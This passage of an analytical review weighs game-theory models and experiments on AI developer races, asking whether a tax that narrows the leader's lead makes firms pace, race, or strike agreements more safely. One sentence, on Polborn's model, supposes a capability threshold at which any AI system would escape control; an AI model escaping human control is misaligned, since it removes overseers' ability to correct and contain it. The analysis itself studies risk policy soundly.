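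A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β. (These symbols are unrelated to the exponents in Jensen and colleagues' model.) Research costs nothing. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so the trailing firm can race to catch up without adding risk.

In Fudenberg and Koh's racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In their pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races, and the leader responds in whatever way is best for it, which may mean slowing down or pausing until the laggard catches up. Once the firms are tied at the safety threshold, both move at speed g and face no further risk. If they are tied a little above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, and if far above it, they race.

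Two hazard cutoffs determine which profile can be an equilibrium. Tied firms' profits grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Pacing together is therefore better for both only if the hazard is higher than the difference, (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, the firm gives up (1 − g)α of growth by slowing to speed g, and its rival's progress hurts it either way. It will slow down alone only if the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α.

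These comparisons use the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing rate. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and tied firms cannot pace together permanently |
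| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at all times is not |

These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is low and the firms care enough about near-term profits, tied firms race even if their choices can depend on everything that has happened so far.

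### When a leader will wait

Between the cutoffs, whether the leader waits depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the values above and an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the laggard has 0.10. If the laggard will keep racing after it catches up, the leader races, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit and waiting for the laggard is worth 0.3396. If the laggard will pace after it catches up, waiting is worth about 0.370 by the same formulas, so the leader waits.

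In this example, a larger lead also makes the leader less willing to wait for the laggard to catch up. The leader's profit doesn't grow until the two are level, because its own progress and the laggard's cancel out, so a longer wait means more forgone growth. If the laggard will pace after catching up, the formulas imply that the leader waits when its lead is below about 0.29 and otherwise races forever. A tax that cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 could therefore turn a permanent race into a safe one.

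The best theoretical case for a levelling tax is probably that a narrower lead can make the race safer, but whether it does depends on the level of hazard. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms would both race even when level. Between the cutoffs, a tie makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is also an equilibrium and the tax gives the firms no reason to expect one over the other. A leader that starts far above the safety threshold may also keep racing, even when the hazard is high enough to support pacing from other starting positions.

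A progressive profit tax could help without changing the lead, because it makes after-tax profit grow more slowly than pre-tax profit. A flat tax doesn't change the cutoffs, since it takes the same share of profit under every strategy. If doubling a firm's pre-tax profit raised its after-tax profit by only 74%, α and β would both fall by a fifth, and the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.4 and 0.8. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, racing at all times would then no longer be an equilibrium. Spending the revenue on safety research would lower the cutoffs by the same amount if it raised g from 0.5 to 0.6.

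### Seeing what the rival is doing

A firm can respond to its rival's speed only if it can observe that speed. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret for a fixed delay before deploying them. During the delay, a firm that is supposed to pace can race unnoticed and build a lead. With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the same example, pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a secret racer to gain a lead of about 0.30. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay.

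Publishing the compute figures that a tax authority collects could make secret racing harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities often increases the danger, because each team chooses its safety level only once and cannot use the information to reward restraint. Firms under the tax can use the published figures to slow down together.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, published in July 2026 in *Racing to Ruin*, starts with two firms that are already level. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each sees at once when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. But if each learns this too slowly, or suspects that the other is a type that never stops, these evenly matched firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain.

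*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. It describes a winner-takes-all race in which a disaster does the same harm to every player, no matter who deploys first. Each player expects that harm whether it waits or deploys, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster doesn't restrain the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the harm does affect the decision, because a leader that slows down makes a disaster less likely. The models differ on whether one developer's restraint can reduce the danger or its rival would cause the same disaster instead.

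### Agreements that need the right gap

Rivals might also agree to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact between two states in which the laggard gives up its own research and the leader, in return, hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one. The gap between them therefore stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, and one will eventually produce a transformative AI that benefits the winner and harms the loser. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states, but there are fewer under the pact because only the leader does research.

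In one example, the pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard is too little of a threat. A tax that narrowed the gap from three to two would therefore make the pact possible, but narrowing it from two to one would make the pact fail.

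Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on the rewards. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind stays out of the race, with or without shared technology. Narrowing the gap could bring it back in. If transformative AI matters less, the leader may be unwilling to share however wide or narrow the gap is. In the same example, reducing the loser's loss from 4 to 1 per period rules out the pact.

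A leader that pays a laggard to stay out of the race has a reason to keep paying only while the laggard could return. Such a deal can fail because the gap grows while the laggard stays out, until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that expects this will refuse the deal or break it early. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to return, so the leader still has a reason to pay.

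The real-world case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers made this concession when several countries were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade. It shows that such a bargain is possible, but it is weak evidence for a precise range of gaps, because security guarantees also helped persuade countries to join and nuclear weapons already existed when negotiations began.

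*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that a narrower gap makes a different kind of agreement harder, one in which two countries pause capability research and each pays for monitoring to catch secret work by the other. In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as it gets closer. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program would catch up faster as time passed. Both countries would still find it worth paying for enough monitoring until month 18.9.

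In this invented scenario, a follower with as much compute as the leader but still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the countries would be willing to pay for, so the agreement could not start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make it possible again. This case matters for a compute tax because the tax would bring the rivals' compute closer together before their capabilities. Countries that were equal in both could keep an agreement going for a while only if a cheater needed a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a six-month lead were enough, the agreement would again fail from the start.

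A tie is much safer when no lab can break it. In Gan's three-lab model, described earlier, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 6% if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because no lab can get ahead and so none gains a competitive advantage from speed. In practice, labs would publish more slowly and less completely, and foreign rivals could use the findings too. A tax that brought developers level would not have this effect, because each could still profit by pulling ahead again.

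### Why the models disagree

The models in which closeness is dangerous differ from these mainly in when developers make their choices and who can cause a disaster.

| Model | When developers choose | Who can cause a disaster | Effect of narrowing the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Once | The winner | Makes the leader less careful |
| Jensen and colleagues | Once | Either developer, or only the winner | Depends on how hard it is to make better systems safe |
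| Stafford and colleagues | Every period | Any state that deploys | Can stop a desperate laggard from gambling, or bring a weak one into the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuously | The firm with the highest capability | Can persuade the leader to wait if the hazard is high enough |
| Stafford and Trager | Every period | Any state that does research | Can make a pact possible or destroy it |

If developers choose only once, a leader with a close rival can protect its position only by giving up safety. If they choose repeatedly, the leader can slow down, then speed up again if the laggard doesn't cooperate. Real developers choose repeatedly, which favors models with repeated choices. But they also keep some of their best AI systems secret, and a developer that could win outright in one undetected burst of research would face something close to a single choice.

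The laggard's power to do harm matters just as much. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laggard never wins when capabilities are public, so making it more cautious has no direct benefit. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, the laggard can cause a disaster itself, so giving it a reason to be patient can save both sides. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard is harmless while it is behind, and catching up helps only because of what the two firms do afterward.

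Finally, the trailing developer must already have a realistic chance of getting ahead by taking risks. An AI developer that is a few months behind could skip its safety tests and release its best model early, and in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who trailed were more inclined to take the unsafe option. But if releasing early had little chance of putting the developer in front, the developer would have little reason to do it, and helping it catch up could give it one. Governments could check whether trailing developers already test their models less than the leader does, but it would be much harder to find out in advance whether two developers would slow down together once a tax had made them equal.

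## Rivals' speed and the number of serious contenders

Most of the safety models so far have two developers. A progressive tax would apply to a larger field and, by design, mostly spare the smaller developers. They could speed up while the leader slowed down, and some that would otherwise have quit might stay in the race. Applying the models below to such a tax is again an extrapolation.

### Dividing resources among more firms

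*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe (called "doom" in the paper).

They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads the firms to spend more of it on speed and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. A toy calculation, much simpler than their model, suggests why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, the chance that its AGI is safe is proportional to its own spending on safety, and it cares only about winning safely. If two firms hold 50 units of resources each, each spends 16.7 on speed and 33.3 on safety.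 If four firms hold 25 units each, each spends 10.7 on speed and 14.3 on safety. Total spending on speed rises from 33 units to 43, and the winner has spent less than half as much on safety.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on the number of firms. Below a critical market size, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). Extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each can spend on both safety and speed, but they make it more dangerous past the critical size.

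The effect of a tax that reduces the largest firm's resources depends largely on what happens to the compute that firm gives up. Chip factories can't expand quickly, so if the leader buys fewer chips, its rivals may buy them instead, perhaps at a lower price. The industry would then have as much compute as before, spread more evenly. This resembles the fixed pool split among more firms, though the model's result concerns the number of firms and not how equal they are.

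If the tax led developers to buy fewer chips and nobody else bought them, the industry would have less compute. AGI would probably arrive later, but in a market with few firms the leader might also cut its safety work. The tax looks better in a market with many firms, where having fewer resources both delays AGI and lowers the risk. But a very expensive technology tends to leave only a few firms at the frontier, and the number of firms needed for less compute to lower risk comes from the model. Nobody has measured it for the real industry.

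Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggested limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. That combination is almost the reverse of a tax that protects small developers, and it conflicts with the goal of limiting concentrated power. A government could tax the leader without encouraging more firms to compete, but only if it gave up the usual exemption for developers close behind.

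### What a month's head start is worth

Gan's model makes it possible to calculate how a narrower lead changes each lab's incentive to hurry. It covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

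A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth Π. Each lab also has a business worth B, which it keeps even if it loses. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the prize and every lab's business. If there is no catastrophe, a lab whose chance of winning is p has an expected stake of Πp + B.

The chance of winning depends on the gaps between arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ, where κ measures the decisiveness of the contest. For a small change in the arrival date, p rises at a rate of κp(1 − p) per month. The expected stake therefore rises by Π times that amount. Dividing by the stake gives the lab's proportional gain from arriving a month earlier:

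κΠp(1 − p)/(Πp + B)

In the main scenario, κ is 0.075 and the prize is worth three times the business (Π = 3B). A lab that is one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, and each rival has a 22.5% chance. If all three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance.

| Position | Chance of winning | Gain from arriving a month earlier, as a share of the stake |
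|---|---|---|
| Leader, one year ahead | 55% | 2.10% |
| Each of two followers | 22.5% | 2.34% |
| Each lab in a level race | 33.3% | 2.50% |

Levelling the race raises all three labs' reward for speed, by about 19% for the former leader and 7% for each follower. As in the contests discussed earlier, extra speed is worth more when the outcome is uncertain.

A tax on research compute would also make speed more expensive for whoever paid it. For the leader, this added cost could easily outweigh the extra 0.4 percentage points. An exempt follower would have the stronger incentive without the added cost. The tax could therefore slow the leader and speed up the followers, even if they received none of the revenue.

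These results depend partly on the size of the prize. With Π = 3B, the gain from speed happens to be largest at exactly a one-in-three chance of winning. If the prize were ten times as valuable as the business, the followers' gain would fall slightly when the race became level, from 4.0% to 3.8% a month, because they would have more to protect as their chances improved. The leader's gain would still rise, from 2.9% to 3.8%. So the prediction that the leader has more reason to hurry in a level race seems more reliable than the one about the followers.

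### Two, three and four labs

A lab that slows down gives up this gain but reduces the danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The hurdle is the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a lab will accept another month of delay. At a hurdle of 8.3% a month, a month's delay has to lower cumulative hazard by 0.083, which would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

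In a level race with three labs, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.5% through the prize and another 0.25% because money is worth more when it comes sooner. Each lab produces a third of the industry's hazard, so one lab waiting can remove only a third as much hazard as all three waiting. The hurdle is therefore three times 2.75%, or 8.3%. The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of labs.

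| Labs | Total gain from arriving a month earlier | Hurdle for a month's delay | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 2.66% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These are scenario numbers, not estimates. Gan assumed the 50% research share to set κ, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Median answers in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5% to 10%, but those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figures aren't directly comparable. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle for three labs falls to 1.7% a month.

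The large jumps in research's share of compute produce smaller changes in speed. Compute keeps growing throughout the takeoff period, so a lab that delays its research can do the later work with more chips. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1 months. With a fourth lab in the race, every lab devotes the maximum 95% of its compute to research, which leaves nothing for customers. Adding a fifth lab changes neither the speed nor the chance of catastrophe.

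Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House safety accord in September 2026. If all five are serious contenders, an exemption that brought in a sixth would not make the labs in this scenario any faster. Preventing the field from shrinking to two or three would matter much more, because the race in the model is slower with so few labs.

The gain from arriving earlier hardly differs between the rows of the table. The hurdle doubles when the number of labs rises from two to four, mainly because each lab produces a smaller share of the hazard. This follows from assuming that the industry's total hazard stays the same when a lab joins, provided every lab's research share is unchanged. Each new lab therefore makes the existing ones less dangerous, which is implausible, though the assumption helps isolate incentives.

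Gan also tries a variant in which each lab carries a fixed hazard equal to a third of the original total. The gain is then always multiplied by three, giving hurdles of about 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% for two, three, four and five labs. A fourth lab can now make the others spend less on research, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. But the new lab adds its own hazard, and total risk rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs. In this variant, a tax that kept more developers in contention could increase the danger without making any of them hurry.

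### When more rivals make each one more careful

Polborn, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, had reached a very different result a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that recklessness is worst with exactly two competitors and falls as others join.

In this model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its version of a technology. Looser restrictions make a version more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if any version exceeds an unknown safe limit. The most reckless player therefore determines the danger for everyone. A player that is more careful than its rivals gives up power without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium they all choose the same restrictions.

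Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, the chance of catastrophe rises steadily as restrictions loosen, and the contest is fairly decisive (the players' strengths are raised to the power 3 before being compared). A single player would take no risk, because it would have no rivals. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and about 5% with four. Raising the power to 30 increases the two-player figure to 42%, so decisiveness matters far more here than one or two extra rivals.

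Gan's main scenario and Polborn's model differ in how much of the danger a single lab controls. In Gan's scenario, each lab adds its own share of the hazard, and that share shrinks as more labs join. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the whole industry's risk by the full amount, however many rivals it has. With more rivals, a catastrophe harms that player almost as much, but the same loosening is less likely to beat all of them. The result holds as long as no player values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe.

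Gan's account seems to fit accidents that could happen separately at each lab, while Polborn's seems to fit an unknown technical threshold, such as a level of autonomy at which any AI system would escape control. Nobody knows which describes advanced AI better. Even in Polborn's model, extra competitors help only if there are already at least two, and the players may settle on a much more reckless equilibrium than the safest one.

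In the model, how reckless every developer is also depends on the preferences of the one that most wants to win. If, in the same contest, one of two players values winning 0.2 times as much as avoiding a catastrophe and the other 0.1 times as much, the chance of catastrophe is 12%. A profit tax that halved the first player's prize would reduce that chance to 6.7%. If the keener player were a small developer below the tax threshold, a tax on the leader alone would not reduce it. A young company that has staked everything on catching up might well be keener than a large one with other businesses to protect.

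### Holding back one lab

Gan also calculates what happens when one of three evenly matched labs limits its research and the other two respond. This is the model's closest case to a tax that binds only the leader, although the restrained lab chooses its own limit and starts with no lead. If no lab limits its research, all three spend half their compute on it and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

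| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab is restrained | Chance of catastrophe if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The first row uses the research share that would maximize the three labs' joint payoff. When only one lab adopts it, the reduction in risk is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. For the smaller restrictions, the figures are 28% and 30%. One lab's restraint helps in this scenario, and the other two even slow down a little. But the comparison counts against any policy that restrains only the leading company.

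The rivals slow down because they are now competing mainly with each other. In the first row, each has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, and the gain each gets from arriving a month earlier falls from 2.5% to about 2.3%. UChicago Harris reports a similar response in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where competitors should slow down too if a firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly.

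This response isn't guaranteed. Gan shows that when one of N level labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs, the right side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is exactly the ratio in the main scenario, so a small restriction has almost no effect on the others. With four it rises to 8 and with five to 15. Rivals are therefore more likely to speed up when there are more of them, unless they are already racing at their limit. If a progressive tax both held back the leader and kept extra developers in contention, the second effect would make the first less useful.

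Suppose the taxed lab starts with a real advantage instead of level with its rivals. Under the earlier formula with Π = 3B, each follower's gain from speed rises as the tax shrinks the leader's advantage, peaks when all three labs are level, and falls if the former leader drops behind. So a moderate tax could speed the followers up, while a much harsher one would eventually slow them down. But the harsher tax could also drive the leader out, and by the exclusion principle, this can make the others put in more effort in an all-pay contest.

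Taxing the prize would be more promising in this model. If Π fell from three times B to the same value as B, three racing labs would cut their research from 50% of compute to 8.4%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. A progressive profit tax could have this effect if it took two-thirds of the prize and nothing from the ordinary business. Taxing both at the same rate would change nothing, because each lab's gain from speed depends on the ratio of Π to B. Two-thirds is a very heavy tax, but every lab would expect to pay it if it won, including labs that were small when the race began.

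Spending the revenue on safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe less than it first appears to. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs did not change their behavior, the chance would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

### The reward for deploying first

Developers also decide when to release their systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each deploy an AI system immediately or test it for one period first. If both systems turn out to be safe and only one firm deployed early, that firm keeps more than half of the market. Its early users might have given it useful data, for example, or might find it hard to switch.

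Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm with a safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and a firm with an unsafe system pays 1 in liability before the system is withdrawn. A firm that deploys alone in the first period therefore loses 0.10 on average. Waiting avoids this loss because, in this example, a period of testing reveals every unsafe system. If the firms could coordinate, both would wait.

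The advantage of going first can still make developers hurry. It equals the chance that both systems are safe times the extra market share the first firm keeps. If the two systems have partly similar flaws (a correlation of 0.5), both are safe 32.6% of the time.

| First firm's later market share | Expected gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.131 | Both deploy early |
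| 70% | 0.065 | Both deploy early, or both wait |
| 60% | 0.033 | Both wait |

In the first row, the gain exceeds the expected loss of 0.10, so each firm deploys early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the second row, a firm prefers to wait if its rival waits. If its rival deploys, it prefers to deploy too, because the two firms split the market and each expects to lose only 0.05 in the first period. Early deployment by both hurts both firms, but neither can avoid it by waiting alone. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the fear of missing out.

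A progressive profit tax would reduce the reward for being first, but it would not help a firm that came second and was left with a tenth of the market. Suppose the tax took half of any profit above what a firm would earn from half the market. In the first row, a firm would then do better to wait if its rival also waited, but it would still want to deploy if its rival deployed. The tax would make a safer outcome possible, but each firm would still have to trust the other to wait.

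The incentive to release early also depends on how similar the two systems' flaws are. If the first firm's later share is 80% and the flaws are unrelated, the gain from going first is 0.061, and both firms could wait. If the systems always share the same flaws, the gain rises to 0.135 and both firms deploy early. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, in which case the firms compete for customers and an early start helps. Exempt developers that caught up by copying the leader's methods could therefore face more pressure to release early than those that found their own.

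Competition can also make firms deploy later than would be best for them jointly. When tests are unreliable and the systems are similar, each firm may wait for the other to deploy first and reveal any danger. Choi and colleagues do not treat this delay as a problem when they discuss policy for catastrophic risk. If the possible damage is large enough and the future isn't weighted too heavily, society is better off when nobody deploys in the first period.

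They recommend making firms liable for more of the damage they cause and reducing the advantage of going first, for instance by supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think direct rules on deployment may be necessary. A compute tax that helped a second developer reach the frontier would leave the first-mover advantage in place, and two developers could then pursue it.

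## What experiments and sports data show about close contests

Researchers have tested how people behave in close contests, mostly by studying athletes and by paying volunteers to compete. They measure effort, which is how hard a contestant works to win, and risk-taking, which is how large a chance of failure the contestant accepts to get ahead. The two are easy to confuse, but either can change without the other. For example, a trailing driver might take a dangerous corner without working any harder. None of these studies includes a tax on AI developers, so any conclusion about such a tax has to be inferred from them.

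### Effort against a superstar

Jennifer Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments Tiger Woods entered with their scores in tournaments he skipped. According to PsyPost's *Tiger Woods superstar status hobbled the competition*, the other players scored nearly one stroke worse when Woods played. The effect was strongest among the top-ranked players, who competed with him for the largest prizes. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) reports that the effect vanished during Woods's slumps and that Brown found no sign of riskier play. The golfers seem to have tried less hard, as contest theory predicts when a rival is far ahead. If AI developers responded the same way, a tax that weakened a dominant leader would make the others work harder.

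Later work has weakened this finding. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, rebuilt the data for 1999 to 2006 and repeated the comparison. Their estimates for top-ranked golfers are close to Brown's.

| Estimate | Extra strokes in the first round when Woods plays | Extra strokes over the whole tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's original | 0.60 | 1.36 |
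| Closest replication | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Replication with more tournaments | 0.68 | 1.09 |

These numbers are uncertain because everyone at a tournament faces the same grass and hole positions, so their scores rise and fall together. When Babington and colleagues allow for this, the first-round effect is of borderline statistical significance in the larger sample, and neither of their whole-tournament estimates is clearly different from zero.

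They also looked for the effect with other dominant athletes. Annika Sörenstam dominated women's golf at least as much as Woods dominated men's golf, but her top-ranked rivals played about as well with her in the field as without her. The dominant skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn also had no clear effect on their best rivals' times.

Golf may understate how much a strong leader discourages rivals in a winner-takes-all race, because golf tournaments have several prizes and players with no hope of beating the star can still compete for second place. On the American men's tour, the winner receives 18% of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8%. Babington and colleagues also cite two studies from outside professional sport. In one, less skilled programmers did worse in contests that included star programmers. In the other, people reduced their effort in tournaments with a favorite.

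Tests of handicaps are more directly relevant to a progressive tax. In a 1992 laboratory study, Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt made effort more expensive for some players, then tilted the rules in those players' favor. Tilting the rules raised effort when the cost disadvantage was large, but not when it was small. Caterina Calsamiglia, Jörg Franke and Pedro Rey-Biel ran a contest between children from two schools, only one of which had trained its pupils in the task. A bonus for the untrained children did not significantly reduce either group's performance, and many children did better.

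These handicaps adjusted the scores, so they are closer to a procurement preference for small developers than to a compute tax.

Daniel Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment found only limited support for Harris and Vickers's model of a step-by-step race, which predicts that both sides work hardest when they are close together. There is some evidence that levelling a very uneven contest raises effort, but not much that closing a small gap does. If the leading AI developers are already close, the objection that a progressive tax would make them race harder seems weaker than the theory suggests.

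### An experiment with safe and unsafe steps

The most relevant evidence on risk-taking comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (July 2026). They recruited volunteers online and paired them to play the two-company game described earlier, in which a safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. Players could see each other's past moves and positions. The winner's prize was 100 units, worth £2.

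A player who won or tied a race could lose all earnings from it. The maximum chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of their steps that were unsafe. In the 60% group, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing those earnings. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

Taking a small risk greatly increases a player's expected earnings in this game. Over nine rounds against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe earns 59 units, including half the prize. A single unsafe step would win the whole prize and raise the player's total to 110.4 units. Even in the 90% group, that step would carry only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the player could expect about 99 units.

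Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected that people in the 90% group would play safe more often than people in the 60% group, and that people's taste for gambling, measured by their choice among six bets, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose the unsafe step 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time.

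They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a successful planned test would have been. The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. In the simplest version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe step multiplied the odds of an unsafe step in the next round by about 2.4. (The odds are the chance of playing unsafe divided by the chance of playing safe.)

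The evidence on position is much less clear. When both players had just played safe, being further ahead was associated with less unsafe play, but the result was significant at the usual 0.05 level in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Those versions differ only in whether they account for each player's first move. The coefficient was −0.296 with the first move included (p = 0.048) and −0.238 without it (p = 0.113).

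The relationship between a player's lead and the odds of an unsafe step also depended on the player's own last move. Adding up the published coefficients gives the change in those odds for each extra step of lead.

| Moves in the previous round | Without the first move | With the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −21% | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −4% | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +23% | +19% |
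| Both unsafe | +28% | +23% |

When ahead, players who had just played safe were less likely to switch to unsafe, while those who had just played unsafe were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again. The difference between these two responses is statistically significant in both versions, though the experimenters did not test each combined figure in the table. When they estimated a single effect of position for all situations, they found that leaders played unsafe slightly more, so the paper's title overstates its evidence.

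The results are hard to interpret partly because players can get ahead only by taking more unsafe steps than their rivals. A player who is two steps ahead has taken four more unsafe steps. Habitual risk-takers therefore tend to be in front, which could hide a tendency for people to become more careful once they lead. Controlling for the first move removes some of this problem, but probably not all. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

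A clear effect of leading or trailing on how careful people are would not show whether closer races are more dangerous. Suppose leading made people more careful and trailing made them less careful by the same amount. Narrowing the gap would then make the leader less careful and the trailing competitor more careful, and the two changes would roughly cancel out. An experiment would have to compare narrow gaps with wide ones, ideally by assigning the gap at random.

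The results also have limited relevance to a shared disaster, because one player's setback doesn't hurt the other. If either player could ruin both, a leader might slow down to make a laggard less desperate, as in some of the models described earlier. But people might also take more risks when others bear part of the harm. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Weightlifters who are a few places behind

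Weightlifting measures risk-taking more cleanly, because lifters announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. A heavier lift scores higher if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. It compared each athlete's choices at different stages of the same competition, which removes much of the difference in ability between leaders and those behind them.

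Lifters took more risk, attempting heavier weights, as their rank fell from first place to sixth. Below sixth, the attempted weights fell again, and by about 17th place lifters took no more risk than the leader. In the preferred estimates, a lifter in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kg more than the same lifter would have in first place, about half the usual increase between attempts. A simpler method gives about 0.9 kg.

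This fits the idea that a laggard gambles only while it has a realistic chance of catching up. Prizes seem to matter too. Among neighboring places, risk-taking differed most between first and second and between third and fourth, where the lower-ranked lifter just misses a medal.

Genakos and Pagliero also measured the distance to the nearest rivals. Compared with lifters who had close rivals on both sides, those with a close rival ahead and nobody close behind were encouraged to take more risk and attempted 1.2 kg more. Those with a close rival behind and nobody close ahead became more cautious and attempted 1.2 kg less. Lifters also took more risk when over half the field was within about 10 kg of them.

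The extra risk was modest. Each additional kilogram reduced the chance of a successful lift by about 1 percentage point, so the 1.8 kg difference between first and sixth place would reduce it by about 2 points.

A lifter in first place was at least 10 percentage points less likely to succeed at a given weight than the same lifter in sixth. Tiredness did not explain the difference, and lifters also failed more often at the most prestigious competitions, so Genakos and Pagliero suspect psychological pressure. Such pressure would make lifters fail more often even if they tried just as hard and chose no more risk. An AI developer under pressure might also make more mistakes without deciding to cut corners, though a company can share work among many people and check it before release.

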